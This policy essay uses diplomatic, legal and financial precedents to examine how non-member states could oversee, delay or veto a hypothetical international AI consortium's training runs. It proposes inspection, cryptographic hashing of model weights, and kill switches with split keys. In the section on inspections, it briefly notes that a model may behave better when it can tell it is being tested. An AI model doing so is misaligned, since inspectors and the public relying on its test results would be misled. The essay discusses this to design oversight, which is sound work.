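The Assembly addressed a planned test directly in 1959, when France was preparing to explode its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara. African states objected that fallout could reach them. On 20 November the Assembly voted 51 to 16, with 15 abstentions, to express "grave concern" and ask France to refrain from the test. Outsiders were in an unusually good position, because they knew of the test in advance and had the votes to clearly request that France not carry it out. France still exploded the bomb on 13 February 1960.

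Some neighbours then imposed their own penalties. Ghana froze French assets, and Nigeria expelled the French ambassador after the third test. France kept developing its bomb, but after four tests in the open air it moved its Sahara testing underground in late 1961. African anger, the war in Algeria and the negotiations to end that war may each have contributed to the move.

France returned to atmospheric testing in 1966, this time in Polynesia. The Assembly passed more resolutions, but it was Australia and New Zealand that took France to the World Court in 1973. In June, by eight votes to six, the Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory while the case continued. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and tested that summer and the next.

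In June 1974, however, a new French government announced that it would move its testing underground once that year's tests were over. The Court decided in December that France's public statements were legally binding and closed the case without ruling on whether the tests had been lawful. The lawsuit was one of several pressures on France. Australian unions had boycotted French trade, and New Zealand had sent a frigate to the test zone with a cabinet minister on board. France also lost little by ending atmospheric tests, because it already knew how to test underground and did so in Polynesia until 1996.

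So the outsiders ended most of the fallout but not the weapons programme. A consortium might respond to pressure similarly, by moving a training run to a more secure data centre and then going ahead. That would be a real gain if theft were the main danger, but it would do less about a model that its developers could not control.

The case also shows why a charter should name a court. Australia and New Zealand could sue because they could point to earlier French commitments to accept the Court's jurisdiction. France withdrew its general acceptance in 1974, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s. Unless the charter gives outsiders the right to sue, the Court probably could not hear a case against the consortium's largest member.

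### Mining in Antarctica

In the early 1980s, the states that run Antarctica under a 1959 treaty were negotiating rules for mining there, largely in private. Malaysia argued that the continent belonged to everyone, and in 1983, with support from Antigua and Barbuda, it persuaded the General Assembly to take up the question.

The club became more open at about the same time. In 1983 it began inviting the treaty's non-voting signatories to attend its meetings as observers, and it admitted India and Brazil as voting members. China and Uruguay followed in 1985. Pressure at the UN probably helped, since the club wanted to show that it was not a closed circle of rich countries. But India and Brazil had also begun sending expeditions, which the treaty required for a vote. Malaysia hadn't signed the treaty and remained outside.

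The Antarctic Treaty's members continued to negotiate rules for mining after opening their group to more states. In 1986 the General Assembly called for the negotiations to pause until every state could take part. Most of the treaty's members refused to vote on the resolution. They continued negotiating and adopted a mining convention in 1988.

Australia and France ended the convention by refusing to sign it. Both claim territory in Antarctica, and the convention could not take effect without the countries that do. Australia announced its decision in May 1989, and France soon took the same position. Environmental groups had campaigned hard in both countries, and oil spills off Alaska and Antarctica earlier that year had strengthened their case. Some Australian ministers also worried about their country's territorial claim. By 1991 the treaty states had agreed to ban mining altogether.

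The Assembly had mostly complained about who took part and who would share the proceeds. It called for a ban only at the end of 1989, after Australia and France had done so. Its debates helped more countries join, and may have made secrecy embarrassing, but member governments stopped the project under pressure from their own voters.

States outside an AI consortium could try the same thing, using Assembly debates to reach voters in Canada or the Netherlands. This would work only if those governments could stop a training run. Under Intelsat for AGI, that would require four of the smaller founders and the founders' test.

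The Assembly has had more success when a powerful state enforced its request. In 1991 it called for an end to fishing with huge drift nets on the high seas by the end of 1992. The main fishing fleets largely complied, as the United States had threatened to restrict imports from countries that didn't. With an AI consortium led by the United States, the country best placed to enforce the Assembly's request would be the same one that non-members were asking to stop scaling.

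### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution setting up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel reviews existing research and reports each year without prescribing policy. The resolution covers only non-military AI, which leaves the same gap as Intelsat's exemption for national security.

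In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

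Washington objected to a panel that can only write reports, so it would presumably object far more to a binding vote on training. The Assembly vote also separated the United States from governments it would need as partners in a consortium. Such a split is one of the few ways an Assembly resolution might put pressure on members from within.

Because 72 states didn't vote, the 117 in favour were 98% of those voting yes or no but only 61% of the membership. Under a charter that required two-thirds of all UN members to object to a run, an objection would need 129 votes, 12 more than this popular and harmless proposal received. Counting only the votes cast would make the right to object much easier to use.

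The panel could assess the risks of AI as the radiation committee assessed those of fallout. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the panel warned in preliminary findings published in July that safeguards were failing to keep up with AI's capabilities. But the panel reviews published research, which is a poor way to judge an unreleased model. The radiation committee's scientists could measure fallout in their own countries without asking the testing powers, whereas nobody outside a consortium could examine its next model unless members gave them access.

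The panel's priorities may also differ from those of someone worried about training accidents. Glenn quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying that most members are more concerned with present harms, inequality and concentrated power. Bengio expected the report to mention deception by AI but, because of resistance from industry-affiliated members and ordinary academics, not the loss of control that might follow. This second-hand account predates the preliminary report, but it suggests that outsiders' representatives won't automatically focus on catastrophe, and many of them have good reasons to care about other things.

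The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies and researchers discussed AI's risks, unequal access to AI and human oversight of it. The meeting ended with calls for inclusive governance and practical action, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Dialogue had no power to approve or stop anyone's AI training. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

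Outsiders could use the Dialogue to question a consortium in public, but the Dialogue meets for only two days a year, so a training run could begin after one session and finish before the next.

### A debate whenever a run crosses the threshold

The Assembly adopted a rule in 2022 that would solve this timing problem. Whenever a permanent member of the Security Council casts a veto, the Assembly's president must call a debate within ten working days, even if no state requests one. The Assembly also invites the Council to send it a report at least 72 hours before the debate. The first such debate took place in June 2022, after China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea.

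The rule makes permanent members explain themselves, but it leaves the veto intact. The United States still vetoed Gaza ceasefire resolutions in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A similar debate about a training run would probably have a modest effect. If the members in the worked example valued avoiding the embarrassment at $0.1 trillion, the highest accident probability they would accept would fall from 20% to 19%. The debate would matter more if it helped governments in the consortium that already had doubts.

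Copying the rule would also require a different trigger. A veto is public, but a consortium could start a training run in secret or deny that the run was large enough to require a debate. The Assembly could therefore also let the scientific panel, or any ten states with credible evidence, call the debate.

The Assembly could adopt such a rule tomorrow, without the consortium's consent, because it would only be arranging its own meetings. Making the consortium wait for the debate, or obey the result, would take an article in the consortium's charter. It might read:

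1. The Consortium shall notify the President of the General Assembly at least [90] days before it starts a training run that is likely to pass the dangerous threshold.
2. It shall publish its reasons and a summary of the safety evidence at least [two weeks] before the Assembly's debate.
3. The run may not start until the Assembly has voted, or until [60] days after a complete notice if it has not voted by then.
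4. Members shall accept a request not to proceed if two-thirds of the non-member states voting support it, and those in favour represent at least half of all non-members' population.

Paragraph 4 contains the same kind of promise as the treaty with Italy. Members could speak in the debate, but only non-members' votes would count. If the United States rejected Paragraph 4, the first three paragraphs would still secure notice, evidence and a short delay.

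The Assembly normally meets in public, and secrets shared with 193 delegations would soon leak. The full evidence would therefore have to go to a few inspectors chosen by the non-member states, as suggested for military runs.

The 60-day limit stops the Assembly from blocking a training run by doing nothing, but it also gives consortium members a reason to keep delegates busy or pay them to stay away.

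## Observer seats, consultation and complaint rights

Observer seats, consultation and complaint rights cannot stop a training run, but they can give non-member states evidence or time, or oblige the consortium to answer their objections. Governments grant these rights more readily than votes or vetoes, and physicists, nuclear regulators and development banks have decades of experience with them.

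### Observers at CERN

Several plans for a shared AI project are named after CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Each member state has one vote on CERN's Council, and some non-members may attend as observers. Under the rules of procedure that CERN (2023) adopted, observers' access depends on the type of meeting. Anyone may attend the Open Council. Observer states may also attend the Restricted Council, but only for items the Council agrees to let them hear. They may attend the Closed Council only if its president invites them.

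Papers normally arrive 14 days before a meeting, or 7 if the decision cannot wait for the next meeting. Observers may speak, but the Council has no duty to reply, and observers cannot propose amendments or move to postpone an item. An AI consortium could easily improve on this by letting observers move for a postponement too. Members could still vote the motion down, but the minutes would record which governments voted against it.

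Observer states also have to pay. Japan had to contribute at least 25 million Swiss francs to become an observer for the upgrade of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (CERN 2024). It had agreed to contributions in kind worth 23 million, and one of its laboratories added 2 million in cash to reach the minimum. Japan's seat covers only business about the upgrade and ends when that project does. Two-thirds of all members must approve a new observer. The Council can also take a seat away, and CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. Even associate members such as India and Pakistan, which pay into the general budget, have no vote.

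A consortium that copied these rules would choose its observers based on what they paid, regardless of how exposed other countries were to an accident. It could also remove an observer just when relations were at their worst.

Two outlines of a "CERN for AI" don't mention observers. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues that superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, so the project that builds it should be accountable to all of humanity. But none of the four steps in his short plan (secure data centres, safety research, scaling, and sharing the results) gives non-members a seat. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues want the EU to spend 30 to 35 billion euros over three years on its own laboratory. They list partnerships with "like-minded" countries outside the EU as an essential feature, but those are a different group from the countries at risk. MIRI's treaty comes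 closer, since its two-country council may invite other signatories to its debates, but the council chooses whom to invite.

### The Espoo Convention

The Espoo Convention is a 1991 treaty on projects in one country that could seriously damage the environment in another. It gives the neighbouring country a written answer as well as a hearing. The steps, which UNECE, the UN commission that administers the treaty, lists in a leaflet, work like this:

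1. The country planning the project notifies any neighbour it may affect, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public.
2. It prepares an assessment, which must cover reasonable alternatives, ways to limit the harm, and gaps in knowledge.
3. The neighbour's authorities and public comment.
4. The two governments consult each other, including about the option of not building.
5. The first country decides, taking "due account" of the comments and consultations, and sends the neighbour its decision and reasons.
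6. The two countries may agree to monitor the project afterwards.

If important new information appears before work begins, either country can ask for another consultation on whether to revise the decision. An AI consortium would also need this rule during training, when much of the important information would appear.

"Due account" means the government must consider objections but may reject them. The treaty, formally the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, also lets countries withhold information to protect commercial secrets or national security. In an AI charter, the same exceptions could allow almost everything outsiders wanted to see to be withheld.

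### Two nuclear plants near borders

Belarus built the Astravets nuclear plant about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Lithuania complained under the Espoo Convention in 2011, after Belarus failed to answer its questions about safety. The treaty's Implementation Committee took nearly two years to report. In April 2013 it found that Belarus had chosen the site before telling Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *The Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee finds that Belarus breached the international convention*. Belarus began construction later that year.

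In 2014 the parties to the Convention declared that Belarus had violated four of its articles. They asked Belarus to cooperate with Lithuania and to invite the International Atomic Energy Agency to assess the site, according to NucNet's *Belarus nuclear plant in non-compliance with Espoo Convention*. Environmental groups quoted in EuroBelarus' *The public finds the decision of the Convention on Espoo* (2014) thought there were already enough grounds to demand a halt to the project. The parties did not demand one, and their next regular meeting, in Minsk in 2017, ended without a new decision on the plant.

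In 2019 they found that Belarus had not given the public enough information to justify its choice of site. Belarus's Foreign Ministry (2019) replied that the Convention contains no test of what is "sufficient". The term "significant" harm caused the same problem at Intelsat. An AI charter could avoid this problem by listing the documents that a complete notice must contain.

The plant's first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020, nine years after Lithuania complained. In December 2023 the parties unanimously reaffirmed the violations, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations*. Agence Europe's *European Commission closely monitoring implementation of nuclear safety recommendations* reports that in March 2026 Lithuania, Poland, Estonia and Latvia were still asking for a freeze on expanding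 the site until Belarus resolved all the safety issues.

So the procedure produced clear findings of a breach but did not change the decision. The parties could not order construction to stop, and some had reasons to be lenient. Bankwatch, a campaign group, says the EU, under pressure from its own nuclear states, signalled at one meeting that it would not endorse several findings of non-compliance. Members of an AI consortium would be even less suitable judges of whether they had consulted outsiders properly.

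Austria got more out of its dispute over Temelín, a Czech nuclear plant about 50 kilometres from its border. Temelín's first reactor started up in October 2000. Austrian protesters blocked border crossings, and their government threatened to hold up the Czech Republic's entry into the EU, which needed every member's consent. In December the two governments agreed at Melk, in Austria, on an environmental assessment, safety talks involving the European Commission, and a direct line for information about incidents. A second agreement, in November 2001, added specific safety measures and a way to monitor them.

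Austria then let the entry talks proceed. About 915,000 Austrians signed a petition in January 2002 demanding a veto on Czech membership unless Temelín closed, but both reactors went into service and still run. Upper Austria, the neighbouring province, also asked an Austrian court to intervene. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not use its law against an officially authorised Czech plant while exempting plants it had authorised itself.

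The Espoo Convention explains little of the concessions, because the Czech Republic joined it only in 2001. Austria's leverage came from its vote on Czech membership of the EU. Lithuania had no comparable leverage over Belarus, though it did stop buying Belarusian electricity.

Concessions of this kind could still be worth a lot to outsiders. In the worked example from the first section, if consultation led to safeguards that cut a run's chance of an accident from 10% to 7%, outsiders' expected loss from accidents would fall by $1.2 trillion, to $2.8 trillion. They would still prefer that the run not happen, since they expect to gain only $0.5 trillion from it.

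### The lawsuits against CERN's collider

Outsiders with no right to be consulted may turn to the courts. In 2008 several people went to court to stop CERN from starting the Large Hadron Collider because they feared its collisions might create tiny black holes, or "strangelets" (clumps of exotic matter), that would consume the Earth. The dispute is the closest precedent for a group of states judging a claimed danger to the whole world on everyone's behalf.

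CERN has legal immunity in its host countries, so its opponents sued elsewhere. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii, arguing that American law required an environmental impact statement before the government helped with the Large Hadron Collider. The United States had contributed about $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost. In September the judge dismissed the case because such a small share did not make the collider a major federal action.

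An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010 on the different ground that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. They had not shown a credible threat of harm, and an order against the American government would not have helped them, because the government did not control the collider.

In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused to issue an emergency order against CERN's experiments. In February 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a German citizen who wanted her government, as a CERN member, to act against them. The court held that she had to explain coherently how the disaster she feared could happen, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough, however terrible the disaster.

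None of these courts decided for itself whether the collider was safe, which in practice left the matter to CERN. CERN had published a safety study in 2003, and five physicists, most of them CERN staff, updated it in 2008. A committee of outside scientists appointed by CERN's Council then endorsed the update, and CERN published it in June, less than three months before switching the collider on.

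The main argument was that cosmic rays have been causing collisions at least as energetic as the collider's for billions of years, and the Earth has survived. Critics answered that anything dangerous made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, whereas something made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. Physicists replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop the fast particles, and they have survived too.

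This seems to me a good argument, and physicists anywhere could check it without CERN's permission. The process behind it was weaker, since the people who wanted to run the experiment also organised the review. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out another difficulty, which is that a very low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument for it:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

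Suppose the estimated risk is one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument behind the estimate contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in ten thousand. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. Outside reviewers can make an unnoticed mistake less likely.

An AI consortium could not cite an equivalent of cosmic rays as evidence of safety, because its runs would have no natural precedent. Outsiders would find it easier to show a credible threat than the collider's opponents did. Those opponents had to argue against CERN's view that the risk was negligible, but a consortium's own rules would already treat catastrophe as a serious possibility past the dangerous threshold. And if the United States owned 52% of the project, as in Intelsat for AGI, it could hardly claim in court that it had no control.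 Immunity could still defeat the case, so the charter would have to waive it for claims about dangerous runs.

### Complaints at the World Bank

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as dams and roads. Its board created the Inspection Panel in 1993 so that people harmed by a project could complain without going through their own government. Any two people in the affected area can write to the Panel, whereas Intelsat's users had to send their complaints through its Board. The Panel's three members investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies. Management must respond to their report within six weeks, the board decides what to do, and the Bank then publishes the report and the response.

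The Panel's first case was its most famous success. Nepal planned to build a dam called Arun III for about $800 million, partly with the Bank's money. The Panel registered a complaint on 3 November 1994 (Inspection Panel, *First Request for Inspection*, 1994). The board authorised an investigation on 2 February 1995, and the Panel's report, submitted on 21 June, found failures in the Bank's supervision of resettlement and in the environmental assessment (Inspection Panel, 1995). James Wolfensohn, the Bank's new president, ordered a separate review, which concluded that the dam made no economic sense, and in August he withdrew the Bank's support.

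The complaint's effect is hard to separate from the effects of a new president and a bad business case. But the complaint came before the Bank had paid for construction, which made it much easier for the Bank to withdraw.

According to the Inspection Panel's own history, only two of the first 15 cases led to investigations, and the board rejected four investigations that the Panel had recommended. Management had learned to offer last-minute improvement plans, which gave the board a reason to refuse. A 1999 reform made this tactic harder to use, and over the following decade the board approved all 20 investigations that the Panel recommended.

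Some complaints worked without an investigation. A bridge in Bangladesh had changed the flow of the Jamuna river and threatened the islands that 70,000 people farmed in the dry season. The planners had studied the area in the wet season and so overlooked these people. After the farmers complained in 1996, the Bank and the government drew up a compensation scheme.

The Inspection Panel's *Cases Receipt* lists 192 complaints about projects in 58 countries by October 2026. The Panel had registered 133 and investigated 43, or 22% of the total. The Bank has dropped very few projects as a result. In 2000 China gave up a loan for a resettlement scheme after the Panel found serious breaches, but said it would continue with its own money. Even Arun III was later revived, and an Indian state-owned company is now building a larger version. The Panel's findings can cost a borrower its Bank funding, but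 a similar panel would not have that leverage over a consortium, which would pay for its own training runs.

The Panel also accepts complaints only from the territory of the borrowing country. This rule was meant to keep out foreign campaigners, but it excludes people harmed in a third country, whose position is like that of people outside an AI consortium. Complainants must show that the Bank broke its policies, so they cannot succeed against a dangerous project that complied with all of them. An AI consortium's charter should accept complaints from any country and let complainants argue that the safety rules are inadequate.

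### When the board overrules its own watchdog

The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) identifies further weaknesses in the Panel, which still needs the board's approval to investigate and has no mandate to recommend remedies. Borrowers do not have to tell people that the Panel exists. The task force found fewer such limits at the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which handles complaints about the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm. The CAO can start investigations by itself.

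That independence did not protect the CAO in 2026. After borrowers complained of predatory practices by Cambodian lenders that the IFC financed, the CAO investigated for more than three years and concluded that the IFC had broken its own policies and that borrowers had suffered as a result. In June the board decided that there had been no breach, though IFC (2026) promised the 18 complainants help, including easier loan terms. The head of the CAO resigned the next day. ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) reports that the board then barred the CAO from taking new complaints about microfinance and made it suspend work on 11 existing cases.

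The board had a legal argument, since management held that the policies in question did not apply to microfinance. But a complaints body offers little protection if it can lose a whole category of cases after an unwelcome finding. If an AI consortium's board had the same power to exclude cases, it would be most tempted to use it on complaints about the most valuable training run.

The World Bank Group is now merging its complaints bodies into one, under a single director general. World Bank (2026) says the new body will report to the boards instead of management and will not weaken existing protections. Two law professors who helped establish the Inspection Panel had argued in IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026) for keeping three people in charge of investigations, because a panel withstands pressure better than one person. An AI consortium could follow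 their advice, and should also guarantee the panel's budget for several years and let outsiders appoint its members.

### What a consortium could show outsiders

Consultation and complaints are useful only if outsiders can see the evidence, and an AI consortium would have good reasons to keep some of it secret. Someone who stole the model weights could run the model without its safeguards. Details of training methods could help a rival catch up, and some test results could help a terrorist.

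Brundage makes a useful distinction here. Keeping the weights secret is the same as keeping them secure, since they are only a list of numbers, but keeping the whole project secret is not. Too much secrecy deprives the project of outside criticism, and may lead other countries to think they are in a race. Most of what outsiders need for judging a run could therefore go to all of them, with the rest reserved for inspectors:

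| Material | For all outsiders | For inspectors only |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the run | Total computation, start date, expected capabilities | Chip records, training methods |
| Evaluation results | Scores, failures, and how much effort went into the tests | Dangerous answers, unpublished test questions |
| Safety case (a structured argument that the run is safe enough) | Main claims, assumptions, and results that would stop the run | Security design |
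| Incident reports | What happened, how serious it was, and how staff found out | Logs, flaws that are not yet fixed |
| Model weights | Nothing | Supervised tests inside the data centre, with no copying |

Even disclosing scores carries some risk, because a rival might speed up its own work if they showed that the consortium's unreleased model was far ahead of everyone else's. The consortium could delay the exact figures or report them in broad bands, but outsiders should always learn whether a model had crossed a danger threshold set in advance.

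The new model does not yet exist when the consortium makes a scaling decision, so the evidence has to come from the previous model, smaller trial runs, forecasts, and the plan for containing the new model. Inspectors would then need to test partly trained versions, and certain agreed results would reopen the consultation.

### Who could vouch for the rest

Outsiders would have to trust someone to review the material they couldn't see. It would be better for them to appoint a panel of perhaps three to five inspectors, chosen from experts who could pass a security check, than to rely on the consortium's own reviewers. Using those reviewers would be convenient, but the collider and the CAO show the problems with relying on them. The consortium could object to an inspector on security grounds, but an independent body should rule on the objection, because otherwise members could reject everyone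 they found inconvenient.

Arms control offers a model for inspecting something without revealing its secrets. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would examine sealed material from nuclear weapons and display only whether it passed certain tests. Governments never put the system into use. One difficulty was that both sides had to trust the instrument, since its builder could rig the result or hide a device that leaked secrets.

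For AI, inspectors could bring their own tests into the data centre, run them on the model, and leave with only the results. To make sure they had the right model, the consortium could first give them a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that reveals nothing useful about the weights themselves. If the tested copy produced the same code, it would be the same model. The consortium could still have a more powerful model elsewhere, so inspectors would also have to check that the chip records accounted for its computing power.

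Good test results would still leave room for doubt. A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, and inspectors may fail to discover everything it can do. Their report should list what they could not check, because outsiders might otherwise take "no problem found" to mean "safe".

Secrecy inside the project would make all this harder. Brundage suggests splitting knowledge of the training methods between teams so that one leaker could not reveal everything, but he recognises that too much splitting might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Inspectors would need to move between the teams, and would then know more than most of the staff. This would make them a security risk, which is a fair reason to keep their number small.

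### How long a consultation could hold up a run

The draft clause on scaling decisions gave outsiders 90 days' notice. That would be enough for a real consultation if each stage had a deadline:

- Days 1 to 15: inspectors check that the notice is complete. If it isn't, the 90 days start again when the consortium supplies what is missing.
- Days 16 to 50: inspectors run their tests, examine the secret material and write a report that all outsiders can read.
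- Days 51 to 75: governments and independent scientists comment, and the two sides meet.
- Days 76 to 90: the consortium publishes its decision, with an answer to each main objection.

Inspectors could extend this once, by 30 days, if the consortium had kept them from doing a test. Consultation on a complete notice would therefore take at most 120 days. That is about two-thirds of the six-month lead that MIRI's researchers guess the United States has, though much of the consultation could overlap with preparations for the run.

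Delay alone would hardly affect the decision. If a 90-day delay cost members 2.5% of the $2 trillion they expect to gain in the worked example, the highest accident risk they would accept would fall only from 20% to 19.5%, although a close rival could make the cost much higher. The benefit has to come from what members learn during the delay.

Suppose members put the chance of an accident at 15%. A proper review would find a 30% chance in one case out of four and a 10% chance in the other three. Without the review, selfish members go ahead with the run, and outsiders' expected net loss is $5.5 trillion. With the review, members cancel the run in the 30% case, which reduces outsiders' expected loss to about $2.6 trillion. Members' own expected gain rises from $0.5 trillion to $0.75 trillion, before subtracting the cost of the delay.

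That is a large improvement for a right that cannot block anything. But selfish members would pay for such a review themselves if they knew how useful it would be, so outside inspectors add something only when they find what the consortium's staff would miss or play down. In the other three cases, the run still goes ahead at 10%, and outsiders expect to lose $3.5 trillion.

Complaints would need a faster procedure than the World Bank's. The Arun III case took 230 days from registration to report, by which time many training runs would be over. The charter could let a majority of the inspectors pause a run for 14 days while they investigated a serious complaint, and require the consortium to reply in writing before the run resumed. Developers routinely save partly trained models, so a pause would not destroy any work, and the consortium could use the chips for other tasks in the meantime.

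## Vetoes and shared shut-off controls

Consultation and public debate leave the decision with the members. Non-member states need a veto or a blocking share of the votes to be sure they can stop a training run that the members support.

The cost is that outsiders would also stop some good runs, which in the worked example are those with an accident probability between 1.25% and 5%. Refusing a run at 3% would cost the world an expected $1 trillion. Members could pay outsiders to agree, but how well that would work depends on who holds the veto and what form it takes:

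- One state can refuse on behalf of everyone, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can.
- A majority of a group can refuse, as in a separate chamber of outsiders.
- A state or group can impose a delay. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them anyway.
- Someone can physically control a thing the project needs, such as a key, a switch or a power supply.

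The strength of a delaying veto depends on how close the consortium's rivals are. If a rival were six months behind, a year's delay would lose the consortium its lead, so members would probably treat the delay as a refusal.

### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb. In it, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill combined their countries' work on the bomb and promised that "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent". In exchange, Britain let the American president decide what share it would get of any industrial benefits after the war.

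The United States did ask for consent. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Wilson, Britain's military representative in Washington, warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, uses British archives to show how little attention the request got. Churchill took about three weeks to send a short reply and four more to return the draft instructions, and he initialled the final text on 1 July. Wilson gave Britain's consent on 4 July at a meeting of the committee that ran the partnership, and the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) cover the matter in two short paragraphs. The consent, given twelve days before the first atomic bomb test, set no limit on the number of bombs or the choice of Japanese targets.

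Historians disagree about why Churchill agreed so easily. Britain's official historians thought the government knew it was too weak to refuse, and hoped that cooperating would earn it a share in atomic work after the war. Others believe Churchill wanted the bomb as a threat against the Soviet Union. Hymans doubts both explanations, because Churchill was optimistic about British power and took weeks to answer. He thinks Churchill valued the project mainly as a step towards a permanent union of the two countries, and saw the bomb as just a bigger explosive until he read the full test report on 22 July.

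Churchill's three main advisers on the bomb all had doubts about using it without diplomatic preparation. One of them, Sir John Anderson, who ran the British project, had asked Churchill twice in 1944 to consider international control. Anderson and his colleagues then arranged for the physicist Niels Bohr to make the case in person, but Churchill barely let him speak. Churchill also refused to brief the full cabinet or the heads of the armed forces. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, had known nothing about the weapon. Churchill therefore controlled Britain's veto alone, and he didn't want to hear objections. An AI charter could reduce this risk by requiring each holder of a veto to consult its own scientists and publish its reasons before consenting.

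It is unclear whether a British refusal would have stopped the bombing. Hymans finds it hard to imagine Britain simply vetoing an attack the Americans were determined to carry out. Britain may have had a better chance of influencing the decision a year earlier, when American thinking was still unsettled and Anderson's group hoped to shape it.

### Why Britain gave up the right

Leading members of Congress learned of the secret agreement only in 1947. An official's note attached to Jessup (1950), *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, describes Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper as very disturbed by the consent clause and eager to end it. Britain was in a poor position to resist because it badly needed American economic aid, and Hickenlooper had threatened to oppose further aid. Britain also wanted to regain access to American research, since Congress had cut off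 most atomic cooperation in 1946.

Britain, the United States and Canada began talks in December 1947. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947), the Americans had moved the talks up to keep the subject out of Congress's debate on aid for Europe. The British delegates had orders not to give up any of their stockpile of about 3,200 tons of uranium. Within a month Britain had agreed to give up most of it, to give the United States all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, and to end the consent clause. In return it got an exchange of technical information, which Robert Lovett, the American official in charge, described to Congress as "heavily loaded in our favor" (Lovett (1948), *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*).

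Attlee tried to regain some of Britain's say over the use of the bomb during the Korean War. On 7 December 1950 President Truman told him he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Jessup recorded that Truman refused to put the promise in writing. The next day the two governments published a weaker statement, in which Truman said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. American officials then persuaded the British to delete the original promise from the minutes the two sides exchanged.

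Britain got a new, physical veto a few years later. From 1959 to 1963 it hosted sixty American Thor missiles, and launching one with its warhead armed took a British officer's key as well as an American's. The United States accepted this because it still had few missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from American soil. The British key covered only the missiles in Britain, so the United States could still use its other weapons. A weaker partner's veto seems to last only while that partner controls something the stronger one needs, and to apply only to that thing.

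Countries outside an AI consortium would start from a weaker position than Britain did, because Britain was inside the project and had scientists at Los Alamos, two of the six seats on the joint committee, and uranium. Most outsiders would have nothing comparable. But there would be 184 of them, and a veto they held jointly would be harder to bargain away than one held by a single government short of money.

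### Vetoes that belong to groups

The International Seabed Authority, which oversees mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, gives vetoes to groups within its 36-member Council. Four members are large consumers or importers of the minerals found there, four are major investors in seabed mining, and four are major exporters of the same minerals, mostly from mines on land. Each of these groups forms a chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth. When consensus fails, most substantive decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any chamber can block them, so three exporters can stop a decision that the other 33 members support.

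For mining plans, the rule works the other way round. Once the Authority's technical commission has recommended a plan, it goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If the Council does not act within 60 days, the plan normally counts as approved. Two of the four investors can therefore get a plan approved even if every other member votes against it. If a consortium copied this rule, non-member states could have their own chamber and still be unable to stop a training run. To give them that power, the charter would have to require their chamber's approval for each run.

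The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a simpler rule. Since a 1990 amendment, two-thirds of the countries voting can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, if they include most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them. Under the original rule, the countries in favour had to account for at least half of all consumption, which let the biggest users block a change. Governments have always reached consensus, so the voting rule has mattered only as a fallback.

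Under the Montreal Protocol, a deadlock leaves the existing limits in place, so factories keep producing. Non-member states should therefore insist on a double majority for permission to train, so that a deadlock would block the training run, and accept a rule that makes new restrictions easier to pass.

### Shut-off controls in two AI plans

A vote against a training run has no effect if the consortium trains the model anyway. Intelsat for AGI proposes physical controls to prevent this. Leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allows, the founders would also encrypt and split the model weights so that unlocking them required the agreement of at least six of the nine. Forethought intends both measures to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI.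 The draft treaty includes neither measure, and the plan does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone.

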